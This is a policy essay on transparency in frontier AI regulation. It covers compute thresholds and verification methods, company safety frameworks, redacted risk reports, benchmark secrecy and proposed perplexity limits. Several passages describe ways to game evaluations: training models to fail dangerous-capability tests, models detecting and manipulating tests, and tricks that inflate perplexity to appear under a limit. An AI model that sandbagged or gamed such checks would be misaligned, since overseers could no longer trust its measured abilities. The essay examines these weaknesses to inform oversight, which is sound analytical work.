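The model crosses the EU threshold only because the count includes compute used to generate data it was not trained on. If the developer had made all 10 trillion tokens public, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24. An industry submission in 2025 asked the Commission to drop synthetic data from the count, arguing that developers rarely use everything they generate. That is true, but generating many answers and keeping the best also uses compute to improve the model.

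Merged models raise a similar problem. A company could train two 100-billion-parameter models on 10 trillion tokens each, using 6 × 10^24 FLOP per model, and average their parameters into one model. Under the guidelines, it has to add the compute from both runs, which puts the merged model over the threshold.

Safety tests do not count toward the compute threshold, so a company has no reason to skip them to stay under it. Exploratory research does not count either if its only benefit is what the staff learn from it. The most generous exclusion concerns distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one. The smaller model's total leaves out the computing that went into the large model, although the smaller one may inherit much of the large one's ability. New York's legislators had tried to cover distilled models explicitly in the version of their bill that they first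 passed.

California's law counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, but does not mention synthetic data. The same model could therefore have different compute totals under EU and California law.

Companies that adapt someone else's model need a separate rule because they may not know how the original developer trained it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training computation. For the model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

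The total also depends on how operations at different levels of precision are counted. Chips can work faster with less precise numbers, so a developer could try to reduce its total by counting a low-precision operation as a fraction of a normal one. The EU counts every operation equally. The draft treaty converts operations to a standard 16-bit format and uses the higher of that figure and the raw total. If a 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit ones, a run of 6 × 10^23 operations at 32 bits would count as 1.2 × 10^24 and exceed the treaty's limit, while 8-bit operations would still count in full.

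Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the chips achieve. For example, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 30 days at 40 per cent of peak speed perform about 1.03 × 10^25 operations. At 35 per cent they perform about 9 × 10^24, so an engineer's assumption about efficiency can determine whether the estimate exceeds the EU threshold.

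The guidelines allow for this uncertainty by accepting estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent. A provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP might actually have used 1.04 × 10^25. The margin is reasonable for an estimate made before training ends, but it means that an estimate close to the threshold cannot establish which side of it a model falls on.

### What publication gains and loses

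A developer needs to know the EU's rule because the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It would be unfair, and probably unlawful, to punish a company for breaking a rule it could not have known about. Companies also need to know the rule in advance because they choose the size of a training run months ahead, when they order chips and collect data.

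These reasons justify telling developers the rule. Publishing it to everyone also lets outsiders find problems with it, in this case before the rule was final. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the draft suggested 10^22 FLOP as a sign that a model was "general-purpose", a status that carries lighter duties than crossing the 10^25 line. The final guidelines raised this to 10^23 after a public consultation, although the timing alone does not show that the comments caused the change.

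The Commission also published the calculations behind the new threshold, based on eight existing models. The draft threshold would have covered all eight. The final threshold covers all but the model with the most parameters, which has 3.8 billion and used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model less than a sixth of its size is above the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The Commission did not name the models, but it gave enough detail for specialists to recognise some of them.

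Competitors and independent researchers can also use the published formulas to check whether a company has crossed a threshold, but they usually lack the necessary figures. Scher and colleagues cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models whose parameters anyone can download. They could not find confident estimates for many other models because the developers had not released enough data. Providers give the Commission more information than they give the public, and the Commission must protect their trade secrets.

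The main objection to a public threshold is that companies will plan around it, as navies did when they built cruisers to the treaty limit. A developer could stop training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or choose distillation because the larger model's compute does not count. It could also let a finished model work longer on each problem, which uses more compute and can improve the answers but does not add to the training total.

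There is little good evidence that developers are clustering below the thresholds. The two models above are under the EU line, but their developers could have chosen that size to save money or to make the models cheap to run. To show clustering, researchers would need to find unusually many models just below the line and unusually few just above it, and show that this pattern did not exist before the law. The 30 per cent margin would obscure such a pattern even if companies published their estimates. The expectation that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 also suggests that the threshold is not deterring many developers.

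Keeping the threshold secret would not help, since developers, like the navies, have to know their limit. A regulator can do more by keeping some discretion. The European Commission has explained that it can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if the model's test results, number of users or access to tools show that it has a comparable impact. The law lists these criteria without assigning them weights, which makes them harder to plan around but also makes the Commission's decisions harder to predict or challenge. Some governments make the same complaint about the IAEA's tailored inspection plans. According to LexisNexis, the Commission put off further work on the criteria for systemic risk in 2026.

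Obsolescence is a more serious problem, and it affects the threshold in opposite ways. As companies buy more chips, ordinary models pass a threshold meant for the most advanced ones. France and Germany's request for a higher threshold addresses this. Meanwhile, better training methods let developers get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP three years later. A regulator worried about that ability would have to lower the threshold.

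A published threshold can be amended, but the political process may be slow. The draft treaty would let the head of its technical body change a threshold at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Its drafters also want to restrict research on better training methods, which would otherwise weaken any fixed compute limit every year. These restrictions would be much more intrusive than a compute threshold, and governments would have to decide how much of the list of forbidden research they could publish without pointing people towards it.

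### Checking the total without seeing the model

The EU depends mostly on what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked the EU to develop its own ability to verify claims about computing. The EU's Joint Research Centre has published the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which covers the difficulty of checking both declared and hidden training runs.

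Rival governments would trust each other's declarations even less. But neither would want foreign inspectors to copy a model's weights, since anyone with the weights can run the model. The model's code and training data may be valuable secrets too. Several proposals are therefore meant to let an inspector confirm how much computing a developer used without seeing the model itself.

Most proposals for verifying compute thresholds rely on what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The owner of a data centre keeps a register of every job its chips have run. The inspector checks that the register is accurate, adds up the chip time the jobs used, and works out whether the remaining time would be enough for a forbidden training run.

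A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed would perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. To rule out a secret run of 10^25 FLOP there in that period, the inspector would have to account for a little over two-thirds of the computing. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, the inspector would have to account for nearly 97 per cent, or 99.7 per cent in a data centre ten times as large. The lower limits that safety advocates favour are therefore much harder to verify.

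#### Chip logs

The chips could record their own activity. Some already have security features that allow only approved software to start and keep data encrypted while the chip works on it. A chip could use these features to sign a log of its activity, which a secure computer would compare with the owner's register. The inspector would learn whether the log and the register matched but would not see the weights or the code.

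Baker and colleagues think this method could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. It also requires both governments to trust the chip, the company that designed it and the factory that made it. They call for open designs that experts on both sides can examine, as arms control researchers proposed for warhead detectors. Until manufacturers adopt such designs, a government with access to the hardware might be able to forge the logs, and insecure chips might have to be replaced.

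#### Re-running part of the work

An inspector could also repeat some of the declared work. The developer first commits to a record of the training run, divided into short segments. The inspector picks some at random and has them run again in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything. If the results differ from the record, the developer has to explain why.

The inspector does not need to re-run many segments. If 5 per cent of the segments are false and the inspector re-runs 60 chosen at random, it has a less than 5 per cent chance of missing all the false ones. As with chemical plants, the developer can know how many segments the inspector will check, as long as it cannot predict which ones.

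This calculation assumes that a false segment always fails the test. Baker and colleagues list that as an unsolved problem, because a developer might write code or data designed to pass. Chips can also produce slightly different results when they run the same model twice. The two governments would still have to build a data centre that both trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

#### Network and power measurements

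Other methods observe the chips from outside. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the parameters. Inspectors could attach a device called a network tap to the cables between the chips and have a secure computer check whether the traffic fits the declared work. Both sides would examine the device beforehand, and some versions could be added to existing chips.

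A simpler idea, suggested by Scher and Thiergart, is to limit traffic by putting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to anything outside. Such a group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little space. If it produced 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, it would need to send 400 kilobytes a second. A full set of updates for a 100-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, is 200 gigabytes and would take almost six days to send over the same connection. Training needs many thousands of such exchanges. The inspector would only have to check the cables and make sure nobody changed them, without seeing any code. However, researchers are finding ways to train models with much less communication, so a connection that is too slow for training today may be fast enough later.

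Power meters reveal even less about a model. Inspectors could use them to estimate how hard the chips were working and compare the result with the register, but they would struggle to identify the type of work from power use alone, especially if the owner tried to disguise it.

| Method | What the inspector learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip logs | Whether the declared work matches the chip's record | Basic security features exist, but not ones that both sides could trust |
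| Partial re-running | Whether sampled segments produce the declared results | Needs a trusted data centre and better tests for faked work |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
| Connection limits | That a group of chips cannot easily join a large training run | Probably needs only small changes to existing equipment |
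| Power meters | Roughly how much work the chips did | Needs suitable sensors and better models of power use |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know and are willing to say | Available now, but of uncertain reliability |

Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that most of the methods they studied needed years of research. A year later, Baker and colleagues similarly warned that a determined government could probably get around the technical methods until researchers had improved them and tested them by trying to defeat them. Baker and colleagues were more optimistic about the long run, because an inspector could combine several methods that fail in different ways.

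Until then, governments can compensate with physical access, for example by letting inspectors count chips and install cameras. The draft treaty would start this way, keeping inspectors at the chips continuously, and its drafters accept that this risks leaking sensitive information. Coe and Vaynman's problem could recur, because a government might be unwilling to give the access needed to catch cheating.

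None of these methods would find chips that a government had not declared. To find them, both teams of researchers would rely largely on intelligence agencies and on tracking chips from the few factories that make them. The draft treaty would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations at full speed, and about five years at a more realistic 40 per cent of that speed.

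A simple counting rule is also easier to check confidentially than the EU's rule. An inspector with a power meter can estimate how much computation the chips did, but can't tell whether the company was training a model, testing its safety or running an experiment that failed. To apply the EU's exclusions, the inspector would need to know the purpose of each job, and would probably need to see some of the code. The Commission can ask for that information because it has legal authority over the company. Two rival governments might do better with a cruder rule that counts nearly all computation, and a higher limit to allow for the harmless work.

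## Safety thresholds and tests at AI companies

Training compute can suggest that a model might be dangerous, but a developer has to test the model to find out. The largest AI companies have published safety frameworks that describe how they test their models and set safety thresholds, such as the point at which a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the company has to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers or better protection against theft of the model's weights.

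Companies usually publish their safety thresholds in full and their safeguards in outline. They say much less in advance about the tests that determine whether a model has reached a threshold and needs the corresponding safeguards.

### Three company frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include filters, rewards for people who find ways around them, and checks on trusted users who are exempt from them. But Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It promises to publish its evidence and reasoning in regular risk reports.

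Even a precise threshold can be hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers AI that doubles the rate of AI progress. In the policy's example, a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods in a year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, it would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. Only Anthropic has the records to show how much its methods improved and how much of the improvement came from AI.

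The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. One sign of Critical capability in AI research is that developing a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels for its thresholds. It also uses early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a threshold.

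| Framework | Threshold | Test | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Published | Not fixed in advance, with results published later | Company plans published, with separate recommendations for the industry |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Published | General types published in advance, with results for major models | Published in outline, with details decided case by case |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Published | General approach published in advance, with results for major models | Recommended security levels published, with other measures decided case by case |

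Publishing the thresholds lets outsiders compare them. Doubling the rate of progress would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of the fivefold increase that OpenAI treats as a sign of Critical capability, though OpenAI might count it as High. None of the three companies commits in advance to a fixed set of test questions and a pass mark.

Companies have a good reason to choose their tests late, because tests go out of date quickly. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. But a company that chooses its tests late can also choose ones that produce convenient results. The Moscow Treaty had a similar weakness, since each government chose how to count its own warheads.

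Companies can change the safeguards too. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Both companies publish these exceptions, but readers cannot be sure which safeguards will be in place next year.

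### What California makes companies publish

These frameworks were voluntary until the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, required the largest developers to publish one, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses its thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights. It must also cover risks from models the company uses internally. A company that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

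When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

The law leaves companies to choose their own thresholds and tests. It mainly requires them to follow their own frameworks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about those frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies some reason to keep their frameworks vague, since a vague promise is harder to break.

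A company may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the full text for five years. The company does not need an official's approval before redacting, so the five-year rule matters mostly if the state investigates later.

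| Information | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public, with redactions | At least one review a year, with important changes published within 30 days |
| Summary of a new model's risks | The public, with redactions | By the day of release |
| Summary of risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
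| Report of a critical safety incident | The same office, outside the reach of public records requests | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Unredacted text | The company keeps it | For five years |

If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the company has only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The public therefore learns least about models that companies use but have not released. These may be a company's most capable models, and its researchers may already be using them to build the next ones. Even the state receives only a summary of the risks, which it must restrict to staff who need to see it.

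The compute threshold creates another gap. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The law's definition of a frontier model excludes models below that threshold, so it does not require developers to publish a risk summary when they release them.

### Anthropic's redacted report

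Anthropic's policy goes further than the California law by committing the company to a risk report every three to six months. The company published a redacted version of its second report on 14 August 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the published version was 186 pages long and revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

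Anthropic redacted the report but still published some embarrassing information. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also admitted that filters meant to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons had not covered 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026 (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

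The policy lets Anthropic redact for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property or privacy, or to keep dangerous information from the public. The company promises to mark every redaction and tries to give a brief reason, but warns that many reasons will be very general. In the first report, from February 2026, the table of contents listed one entire appendix as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers knew it existed but not what it was about. Outsiders learned more from the 1994 annex to START I, which named each type of notice that the two governments would withhold. Those governments were rivals and agreed on what to withhold, while Anthropic decides for itself what to redact.

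Marking redactions also does not reveal what a company never wrote down. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) praised Anthropic for disclosing so much that it could have withheld. But he added that his favourable view assumed the company was not silently leaving out the worst, which readers cannot check from the marked redactions.

Employees and outside reviewers are better placed to test the public version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading. It must also get an outside review if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the redactions would prevent a reader from meaningfully judging the report's conclusions. The company's leaders, its board or the trust that helps oversee it decide whether the redactions would do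 so.

The research group METR has already reviewed part of the February report. Its reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, read a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on evidence the public could not see. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it published its original review alongside an updated one and recommended reading the original. Readers could therefore see METR's assessment of the version it first received.

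### Who should see the test questions

Once a developer publishes a test's questions, they can end up in the training data of later models, by accident or on purpose. A model may then memorize the answers, and its score will overstate its ability. Keeping the questions private avoids this, but everyone else has to trust whoever holds them.

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, shows what can go wrong. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 and kept almost all of the problems unpublished. The best models could then solve fewer than 2 per cent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent. Around the same time, Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support for the project.

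In January 2025, after a complaint on the internet forum LessWrong, Epoch confirmed that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and admitted it should have pressed harder to tell contributors earlier. It also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems.

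There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this promise. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April, the model solved only about 10 per cent of the problems. This lower score does not show that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model on a different set of problems, probably with more computing power. But people could not easily rule out cheating, which is why they want to know who has seen a test.

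Epoch could have disclosed OpenAI's role from the start without revealing any of the test problems. Selective disclosure for a held-out test would mean publishing who wrote it, who paid for it, who can see the questions, and how the holder checks the answers. Lazear's work on school exams supports deciding separately whether to announce the topics, but even a teacher who announces them should keep the questions secret.

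Epoch responded by setting aside 50 problems and withholding their solutions from OpenAI. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of 250 problems that its developer has seen, but only 30 per cent of 50 that the developer has not seen. If the two sets were equally difficult, a gap that large would almost never occur by chance. Scores of 40 and 30 per cent would be much less conclusive, because a score on 50 problems can easily be off by six or seven points. A small hidden set can therefore reveal heavy cheating but will often miss minor cheating.

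A company wants its model to score high on a mathematics test, but a low score on a test for dangerous abilities, such as weapons knowledge, may spare it the cost of extra safeguards. If the company knew the questions, it could train the model to fail them without removing the underlying ability. Evaluators therefore have even more reason to hide these tests from developers. The questions may also be too dangerous to publish, since a good test of weapons knowledge could help someone trying to acquire a weapon.

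A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Publishing a test in full could make this easier, because a later model's training data might include information about it.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measurement that AI companies normally keep secret. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures for the perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, one token at a time. The measurement comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called the pretraining loss:

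log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

N is the number of tokens in the test, and p is the probability the model gave each token that actually came next. If a model gave the correct tokens in a two-token test probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, its log-perplexity would be (0.69 + 1.61)/2, or 1.15. A lower figure means better predictions.

GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and recent models have scored below 0.8. With natural logarithms, the typical probability (geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct token rose from about 37 per cent to 40 and then to more than 45. Pachocki linked these seemingly small changes to large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps, and a model at about 0.76 began solving important open problems in mathematics. He expected further "transformative capabilities"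 somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70, but did not know what they would be.

Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he accepted this because he thought the industry urgently needed shared safety measures. He proposed that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone was a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that he did not propose a first limit or a date.

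The held-out test text was OpenAI's own internal code. Keeping the code private helps keep it out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the measurement. Pachocki conceded that companies would need a way to compare models measured on different data. He also conceded that the figure does not correspond to any particular task, that it misses progress outside pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go.

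Comparisons also depend on how each company divides text into tokens. Two models might predict a document equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one company splits the document into 1,000 tokens, its model's log-perplexity is 0.80. If the other splits it into 1,250, its model's log-perplexity is 0.64. A limit of 0.70 would stop only one of the companies, even though their models are equally good. Measuring the loss per character would solve this problem, provided that both companies used the same text.

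On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thanked OpenAI for sharing the data and released Anthropic's own figures in return in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Both companies had a competitive reason to keep this information secret, but OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to follow within weeks. Outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, because each company used its own data and units.

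Kaplan objected that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. He showed this with OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

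A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concluded that perplexity gives a rough minimum for what a model can do, but no maximum. This is a strong objection to using perplexity alone, but Pachocki had already pointed out the same weakness and proposed using other measurements as well.

Kaplan also thought the measure would be easy to game. A developer under a limit would want its figure to look worse, and according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, he thought a company could do this while barely reducing the model's real ability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z, because it gives Z a probability of zero, would have infinite perplexity on any test containing a Z but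 could still be extremely capable.

A developer could also use a subtler trick, training its model to give a probability of one in a million to one harmless token in every hundred. Each of those tokens adds 13.8 to the total, which would raise the model's average log-perplexity from its true value of 0.70 to about 0.83. The model would then appear to respect a minimum of 0.80.

Larsen and colleagues think capable auditors could catch obvious tricks by reading the training code and data, or by giving the model a little more training to bring out hidden abilities. But some cases would be unclear, such as when a company changes its training objective for a plausible technical reason. They also think an independent body could easily build a test for all companies to share. The body would have to keep the test secret, because a developer that knew its contents could train its model to do badly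 on it.

Kaplan's remaining concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to teach models to pursue the wrong goals. Companies could also use the delay to find better training methods (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Larsen and colleagues worry about this too, because a company with a stock of unused methods could catch up quickly once the limit was lifted. They still support the proposal because they think it would gain some time and could be improved later. Kaplan would rather track a combination of finished models' abilities, their skill at evading monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

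### Embedded evaluators

Because all of these measurements come from inside the companies, Kaplan wants outside auditors to verify them for models that the public cannot use. His colleague Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was following its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models.

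Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 without waiting for its rivals. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by November the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had encouraged other companies to take similar steps. *AI #197*, by thezvi, notes that OpenAI has announced at least some form of the arrangement.

An evaluator inside the company could answer questions that outsiders cannot settle from published documents. On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or would see when training began. An evaluator with access to the internal schedule could confirm the delay without publishing the company's plans. The evaluator could also see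 which tests the company had run but not reported.

What evaluators may tell the public depends on their agreement with the company. Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers of its risk reports suggest what such agreements might allow or forbid evaluators to disclose.

| Information | Reviewer may see | Reviewer may publish |
|---|---|---|
| The company's reasoning about risk | Yes | An assessment, including disagreements and criticism of the company |
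| Redacted passages | Yes, except where the law or the company's legal rights prevent it | Whether the redactions are reasonable, but not the text |
| A model's design, cost or size | Where the report covers them | No |
| National security information | Only where the law allows | No |

Under these terms, a reviewer could say that a redacted passage had changed their opinion of a model's safety, but might not be able to explain why. Readers would have to decide whether to trust the reviewer. Senator Percy faced the same difficulty in 1979 with secret evidence about Soviet compliance.

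To keep reviews independent, Anthropic requires that reviewing organisations have no financial interest in the company and that the people involved have no close personal ties to its staff. It also says it should avoid reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on such work. But it chooses the reviewers itself, subject to approval by its oversight trust.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some large banks. Bank supervisors also keep most of what they learn private, and American regulators do not publish their safety ratings of individual banks. But the supervisors work for an authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour, and the bank cannot remove them. An AI company that has invited evaluators in can end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding. Amodei now wants Congress to require embedded evaluators, according to UA.News'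 *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

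## How rules for frontier AI are being negotiated

Anthropic wrote the terms for its own evaluators, but rules that bind several companies or governments have to be negotiated. Four recent negotiations differed widely in how much outsiders could see.

| Process | What the public could read, and when | What the public could not read |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025 | Changes made during the last four months, until the end |
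| White House accord | A short text on 29 September 2026 | Test methods and standards, which the companies had still to work out |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Nothing until a leak on 16 October 2026 | Earlier versions |
| US–China dialogue | Announcements in September 2026 that it would exist | What would trigger an alert |

### Three drafts of the EU code

The EU's AI Act leaves most of the details of how developers must assess and reduce serious risks to a code of practice. A company can sign the code or show another way that it complies with the law. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and almost a thousand participants joined in, including developers, academics, authors' groups and campaigners. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline.

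The drafts changed most visibly on discrimination. The December 2024 draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The March 2025 draft moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that a code of practice could not narrow a law that legislators had passed. The final version names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them, but companies must consider dangers to fundamental rights when they look for further risks. The protesters could object to a particular change because they had two drafts to compare, though the timing does not prove that their protest caused the partial reversal.

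Organisations representing authors and publishers also complained that the March draft weakened copyright protection, and Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process. Executives at Google and Meta, by contrast, had said in February that the code was going further than the Act.

Publishing the drafts did not give everyone equal influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that developers had separate workshops with the drafters while most participants could only send short comments. The Commission had some legal basis for this, since the Act invites developers to help draw up the code and gives other groups a supporting role. Developers also know the most about how they test their models. But no new draft appeared between March and July, so the public could not follow the final bargaining, which produced the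 compromise on fundamental rights.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Most of the leading Western developers accepted rules that their critics had been able to read in draft. They gave up less than a state does when it signs a treaty, because the AI Act applies to them whether or not they sign the code.

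### An accord without a test, and a leaked bill

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is much shorter than the EU code. It describes four layers of oversight, but it has no common method for testing models and leaves the companies to set the standards at meetings.

Two companies could both comply with the accord while using tests of very different difficulty, and outsiders could not detect the difference from its text. The Moscow Treaty left a similar gap when it let each government count its own warheads. Because of this gap, publishing the accord settled little about openness. It matters more whether the companies will publish the standards they agree on, and whether anyone else can comment first.

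Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill confidentially in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this clause was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

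Companies and campaign groups often give legislators draft bills in private, and this draft would have become public once a member of Congress introduced it. But the leak brought the objections earlier, when Anthropic could change a clause before a sponsor had defended it and would be embarrassed by the change. State officials, who are obvious people to consult about a clause that overrides state laws, had no published text to read.

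The episode is weaker evidence about the rest of the bill. Anthropic agreed to fix one clause, but critics who wanted licensed evaluators or stronger powers to block a model objected to the bill's policy rather than its wording. Early publication can expose such disagreements but will not necessarily resolve them.

### What the United States and China have released

The American and Chinese governments have had trouble agreeing on what to discuss. In 2024 a large American delegation went to Switzerland to talk about the dangers of AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four people who were there, who said the Chinese delegation dismissed the worry about runaway AI as academic and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal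 to limit a capability as "a trap". The talks were closed, so privacy alone did not overcome the mistrust. In November 2024 the two governments did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

China and the United States tried again in September 2026. In a statement carried by Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry announced that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead an AI dialogue and had already held its first session. The two sides would meet again before the end of November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

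The White House released its own fact sheet during Xi Jinping's state visit, but it did not define "incident", as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. According to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it was also unclear what each government would have to tell the other.

The two governments use different names for the subject. The White House calls it "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and said both leaders had agreed to use it, while the Chinese ministry kept "artificial intelligence". The difference may be only branding, but if a rule covered "superintelligence", a government could argue that it did not apply to an ordinary AI agent that had broken into a hospital's computers.

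On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary did not list that item. Neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

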